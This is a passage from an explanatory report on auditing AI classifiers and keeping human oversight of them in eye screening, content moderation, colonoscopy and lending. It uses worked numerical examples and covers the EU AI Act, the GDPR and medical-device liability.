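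Other products may be far worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96% in the Indian government's tests of several systems. Small local tests can provide little evidence about serious disease. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports that a triage tool called DAIRET caught every patient who needed referral in a 2025 study of 1,051 people, but only 25 patients needed referral and none of them had severe disease.

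The case for accepting these verdicts unchecked can hold even if the software is less accurate than ophthalmologists, because software that reaches more patients can find more disease. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. A perfect specialist who sees half of the patients would find half of the disease, while software with 87% sensitivity that reaches 80% of patients would find about 70% of it. But a referral helps only if the patient acts on it. In a randomised trial at 24 Tanzanian hospitals, only 35.9% of patients who needed a specialist saw one within eight weeks even after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026).

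### Content moderation and the limits of appeals

Large online platforms use classifiers to remove posts that break their rules, often before any moderator has seen them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate this automation is. The meaning of these indicators depends on how each platform calculated them.

Appeals are the easiest source, because users bring the disputed cases themselves. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly. People whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal, and moderators decide most appeals correctly:

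| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts removed | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 10,000 | 19,000 | 29,000 |
| Posts restored | 9,000 | 950 | 9,950 |

The platform could report that it restored 1% of the posts it removed, and a critic could reply that 34% of appeals succeeded. Both would be right, but neither figure is close to the true error rate of 5%. Both figures also omit harmful posts that the classifier left up, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

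A platform can do better by drawing a random sample of all posts, including those it took no action on, and having people label them without seeing the classifier's output. Brant and colleagues used this method for eye images. It measures both false positives and false negatives, but still against human opinion. Whether a post counts as harassment depends on how someone reads the rule, and trained moderators will disagree about borderline posts.

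The same law lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. Its decisions are more credible than those of an internal appeal because it has no stake in defending the platform. Unlike a biopsy, however, its review gives a second judgement of the same post rather than a separate kind of evidence, and it covers only cases that users have selected. Moderation has an independent ground truth only for some questions of fact, such as whether a photograph is older than the event it supposedly shows. For other questions, a platform can show little more than that its classifier applies the rules as its most careful moderators would.

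### Auditing a classifier that nobody checks

A classifier can fail for years without its users noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not judge the error rate because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

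The basic remedy is a regular random audit. Suppose a laboratory tolerates errors in 1% of the verdicts it accepts unchecked, and wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. It could establish the right answer for 500 randomly chosen verdicts each quarter and investigate if it finds 10 or more errors:

| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 | Chance of an investigation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5 | about 3% |
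| 3% | 15 | about 93% |

Detecting smaller changes requires much larger samples. The laboratory would have to audit roughly 5,300 verdicts to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% about as reliably.

Sensitivity is even harder to measure for rare diseases. A quarterly sample of 400 eye images like the Indian one would contain about 13 patients with severe disease. If the software caught all 13, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 79%. The Indian team could report a useful figure only by pooling more than four years of samples, which is too slow to catch a sudden fault. A laboratory can instead draw extra cases from the groups where serious errors are likely, such as cases scored just below the referral threshold, as long as it reweights the results.

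Seeded test cases reveal faults faster. The laboratory mixes cases with known answers into its ordinary work and checks whether the classifier gets them right. If the classifier calls a known cancer harmless, the laboratory learns at once that something has broken, perhaps a scanner setting or a software update. The laboratory has to keep adding new cases, because an old set can't reveal that the patient population has changed.

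A programme can monitor a classifier without knowing the right answers. For each clinic and camera, it can track the share of positive verdicts, the spread of confidence scores and the share of unusable images, and investigate when one of them jumps. A clinic that got usable pictures from 96% of patients last year and 72% this year has a problem, even if every verdict it does get is correct. An alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong with the software. ARDA could not grade a third of the images from people over 60, compared with 15% from younger people, so a clinic that starts to see older patients will probably have more unusable images. A classifier can also get worse without setting off an alarm, if new cases look like the old ones but the right answers have changed.

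Appeals and complaints can add cases that a random sample would miss, especially unusual ones, but they depend on people knowing that they have had a bad verdict. A patient wrongly told that her eyes are healthy won't know to complain until her sight fails, so a screening programme should also trace patients who are later found to have advanced disease and check the software's earlier results for them.

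Developers can test a software update on stored cases, but they may need a new trial if they change the kind of input the classifier receives. The maker of IDx-DR paired its system with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. For this change, it funded a new study at eight primary care sites, with the analysis registered publicly. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study's design.

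### Does reliance erode skill?

All of these audits need people who can tell when the classifier is wrong. If reviewers lose that ability by relying on the classifier, the audits lose their value.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the live video, and it helps. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of what happened when the software was off. They looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had brought in the software, and counted only the colonoscopies done without it:

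| | Colonoscopies without AI | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study's weakness is its before-and-after design, which had no random assignment of doctors or patients and no comparison group of centres without AI. Sánchez lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The mix of patients is a particular concern because, once the software was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before. He treats the result as an early signal, and found no other study that measured the loss directly. If the loss was real, it is also unclear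 whether the doctors became less able to recognise an adenoma or looked less hard because they had got used to the software's help. A habit of looking less hard might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Even if the effect is real, it is not a reason to avoid the software. The trials suggest gains of 9 to 14 points with AI, and a loss of 6 points without it matters little to a patient whose doctor has it switched on. The loss matters when the system is down, when a case falls outside the system's domain, and when someone has to audit the system.

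In the quarterly audit example, if the true error rate has risen to 3%, a sample of 500 contains about 15 errors. Auditors who recognise all of them will trigger an investigation 93% of the time. If they come to recognise only 60%, they will report about nine errors on average. The classifier will then seem to have improved, and the chance of an investigation will fall to about 41%.

Auditors should therefore reach their own verdict before they see the classifier's. Experiments on over-reliance already support this, as does the possible loss of skill. The laboratory also needs to test the auditors by mixing in cases with known answers, including some the classifier got wrong. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well clinicians perform without AI and how often they override it, though he notes that nobody has yet shown that these measures make patients safer. The override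 rate is hard to interpret alone because it falls both when the classifier improves and when reviewers stop paying attention. The laboratory can tell these apart by checking whether auditors catch the classifier's known errors.

The audit can use a better test instead of specialists' judgement if one exists, such as the retinal scan, or gene sequencing for some brain tumours. Otherwise, a laboratory may have to pay some specialists to keep reading ordinary cases without the classifier, including easy ones it would get right. Trainees need those cases even more, because a pathologist who has only ever confirmed a classifier's verdicts has never learned to read cases unaided.

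## Responsibility and legal limits

A classifier's accuracy doesn't determine who is responsible for its wrong verdicts or whether the people affected have a right to a human decision, so a laboratory can't settle either question by auditing how often its classifier is wrong. Patients accept blood test results from machines without anyone rechecking each one, and the laboratory is still responsible for them. A defendant may have a right to a judge even if an algorithm would predict his behaviour better. A pathologist who signs a report can be blamed for a mistake they had no real chance to notice.

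### The case for a human decision

The strongest argument for requiring a human decision is that someone who loses her freedom, her job or a loan is owed more than a decision that is likely to be correct. This argument can apply even if people are less accurate than classifiers.

A person affected by a decision should be able to contest it. A credit score, for example, predicts her behavior from that of people with similar characteristics. She may know that the data about her are wrong or incomplete, but this helps her only if someone with the power to change the decision will listen. Listening matters even if it makes decisions no more accurate on average, because she has no part in a procedure that ends the same way whatever she says.

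A person affected by a decision needs reasons she can challenge, and a score of 0.93 alone doesn't provide any. A judge who jails a defendant can be required to explain why, and a higher court can reject an explanation that relies on something the law excludes, such as race, even if the prediction was accurate. Someone also has to be accountable. When software decides, its developer can blame the hospital for misusing it, and the hospital can blame the developer for a bad product. A named person who made the decision can't shift the blame as easily.

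The strength of this argument depends on the decision. A tumour's type is a question of fact, and a patient has little reason to prefer a less accurate answer because a person gave it. Her doctors can defer to a classifier on the type and still explain the diagnosis and let her choose the treatment, as they should. A right to a human decision is much easier to defend when the decision is whether to jail someone, because that also requires a judgement about how much risk justifies jail, and the state enforces it against the defendant's will.

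### A nominal check and a real appeal

The best argument against requiring a human decision is that reviewers often just sign off on the classifier's verdict. A reviewer who approves every verdict hears nobody's objections and has no reasons of her own to give. She may still take the blame, becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called a "moral crumple zone". If she does intervene, she may add errors. Agarwal and colleagues projected that having people check the best AI would increase fact-checking errors by a quarter. People harmed by such errors could complain that a more accurate decision was available.

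Suppose a lender's classifier refuses 2,000 loan applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and the lender has 140 hours of staff time for these cases. It could have a loan officer spend about four minutes on each refusal, and she approves them all. Or it could tell applicants that software made the decision, give them the main reasons, and let them appeal to an employee who spends half an hour on each appeal. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do a tenth of the others. With the applicants' new documents, the employee reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that reach him and 5% of the right ones:

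| | Officer approves every refusal | Automated decision with appeal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases that a person handles | 2,000 | 280 |
| Staff time | 140 hours | 140 hours |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 0 | 80 |
| Right refusals reversed | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 200 | 120 |

The second arrangement is openly automated, but it gives applicants more of the protections that human decisions are meant to provide. They know how the lender decided, get reasons, and can reach someone who may change the result. It also produces fewer errors for the same staff time, because the appeals bring in information the classifier lacked.

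Requiring the officer to check properly, as a supporter of human decisions might propose, could add more errors than it removes. If she corrected 40% of the errors and overturned 5% of the right verdicts, like the reviewer in an earlier example, she would reverse 80 wrong refusals and 90 right ones. A better check would need more time or new evidence, which may be justified when the decision is about someone's freedom.

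A serious weakness of appeals is that they help only the people who make them. In the example, 100 wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence. People also can't appeal a mistake they don't know about, so a right to appeal doesn't help a woman whom screening software wrongly clears of cancer. Even when people do appeal, an employee who rejected every appeal would be no more useful than the officer.

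### Human oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in medicine, hiring, credit and policing. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

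Article 14 requires a person to review every verdict only for one kind of biometric system. A laboratory could therefore probably accept a classifier's confident verdicts unchecked if its staff monitored the system and could step in. No court has confirmed this reading, because Article 14 does not apply yet.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that people can come to trust a system's output too readily. This awareness is a modest safeguard, since a reviewer can know about the tendency and still miss an error. The article does not mention the opposite mistake of overriding correct verdicts. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, and a warning about over-reliance could have made that worse.

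Regulators will also find it hard to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily check a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that the software has an override button and that staff have had training, but needs an experiment with known errors, like the seeded cases that laboratories can use in audits, to find out whether staff override the right verdicts. The same paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

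### Two people for a biometric match

The exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as using software to compare a face on a security camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

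Suppose each of two reviewers would confirm 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 9% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If the same resemblance misleads them both, they will still confirm 30% of the false matches. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the two checks separate and choosing people who don't make the same mistakes. Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match misses some true matches to prevent action on false ones, which makes sense if acting against the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one.

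The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to arrest or deportation, so the exemption can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The postponement

As of December 2026, none of these duties is binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

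- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A system placed on the market before the rules begin to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A diagnostic classifier that a private clinic bought in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years. The amended Act also lets the Commission limit the oversight requirements for products such as medical devices where the rules specific to those products protect people at least as well, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

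### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

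Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, so the lender in the example would have to offer something like its appeal. An automated decision may use health, genetic or biometric data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A medical verdict that no person checks could fall under these rules if it affects the patient significantly enough, as a wrong all-clear might.

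The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

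The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a determining role in whether the bank would lend. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank lacked the information to explain it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

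The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rests on a finding of fact about how lenders used the scores. The ruling therefore doesn't make every score a decision. It also concerned a score that one company sold to another, and a court might reach a different result for a hospital that runs its own classifier. But a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow the classifier can't safely assume that a doctor's signature takes the classifier's output outside Article 22.

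Reviewers and the classifier may often agree because both are accurate, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers depend on it. A better test is to have reviewers judge some cases without seeing its verdicts. In the earlier two-category example, an independent reviewer agreed with the classifier on 77% of cases. If she agrees on 99% when she can see its verdicts, her judgements largely depend on them.

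The Court also said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, as well as the right to challenge the result. Because the law must require both, a right of appeal does not make up for poor testing of the classifier.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change under the "Digital Omnibus" amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which are separate from the measure that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text from April that kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. Under that text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract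 even if a person could have made it.

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but negotiations with the European Parliament have not begun (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). The Commission hopes Parliament will settle its position in early 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expects it to take longer. For now, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

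### Assistive and autonomous medical devices

Medical regulators authorise software for an intended use, so an algorithm authorised to assist a clinician is not necessarily authorised to interpret cases on its own. Assistive software may mark suspicious spots, suggest a diagnosis or move urgent scans up a radiologist's list, but a clinician still interprets the case. Autonomous software, such as the eye-screening system IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, gives a result that the clinic can act on without a clinician interpreting the image.

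Assistive and autonomous devices need different evidence. For an assistive device, the main question is whether clinicians do better with it, which the software's accuracy alone can't show. An autonomous device has to perform well by itself when ordinary staff operate it. The IDx-DR trial tested this.

An autonomous device is still authorised only for a narrow task. A clinic that relied on IDx-DR to rule out eye diseases other than diabetic retinopathy would be using it outside its authorisation. A breast-screening programme that used Transpara to leave scans unread would also exceed the device's certification, which covers only use as an aid to a physician. If a patient were then harmed, the programme would find it much harder to shift the blame to the manufacturer.

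### Who is liable when no clinician reads the case

In malpractice cases, courts generally hold a clinician who read a case with AI support to the standard of a reasonably careful colleague. Neither following the AI nor overruling it is a complete defence. She may still agree with the AI because that seems safer for her, as Albright's bail study suggests judges do.

When an autonomous device makes a wrong diagnosis, no clinician has misread the image, so responsibility shifts toward the manufacturer. The clinic is still responsible for its own part, such as using the device on the right patients, taking adequate photographs and following up referrals. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure against it, and the maker of IDx-DR has said that it does. Neither statement changes the law,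 so an American patient who sued would still depend on ordinary malpractice and product liability law.

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

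A wrong result does not by itself make a device defective. In its trial, IDx-DR missed about 13% of the patients it should have referred, and the FDA authorised it knowing this. A patient it misses might have no claim against the manufacturer, because the device worked as well as promised, or against the clinic, because its staff did everything correctly. A patient whose disease a careful doctor misses can also have no claim, since not every missed diagnosis is negligent. But a manufacturer can state its device's error rate in advance, so a health service could estimate how many patients the device will harm and set money aside to compensate them without proof of fault.
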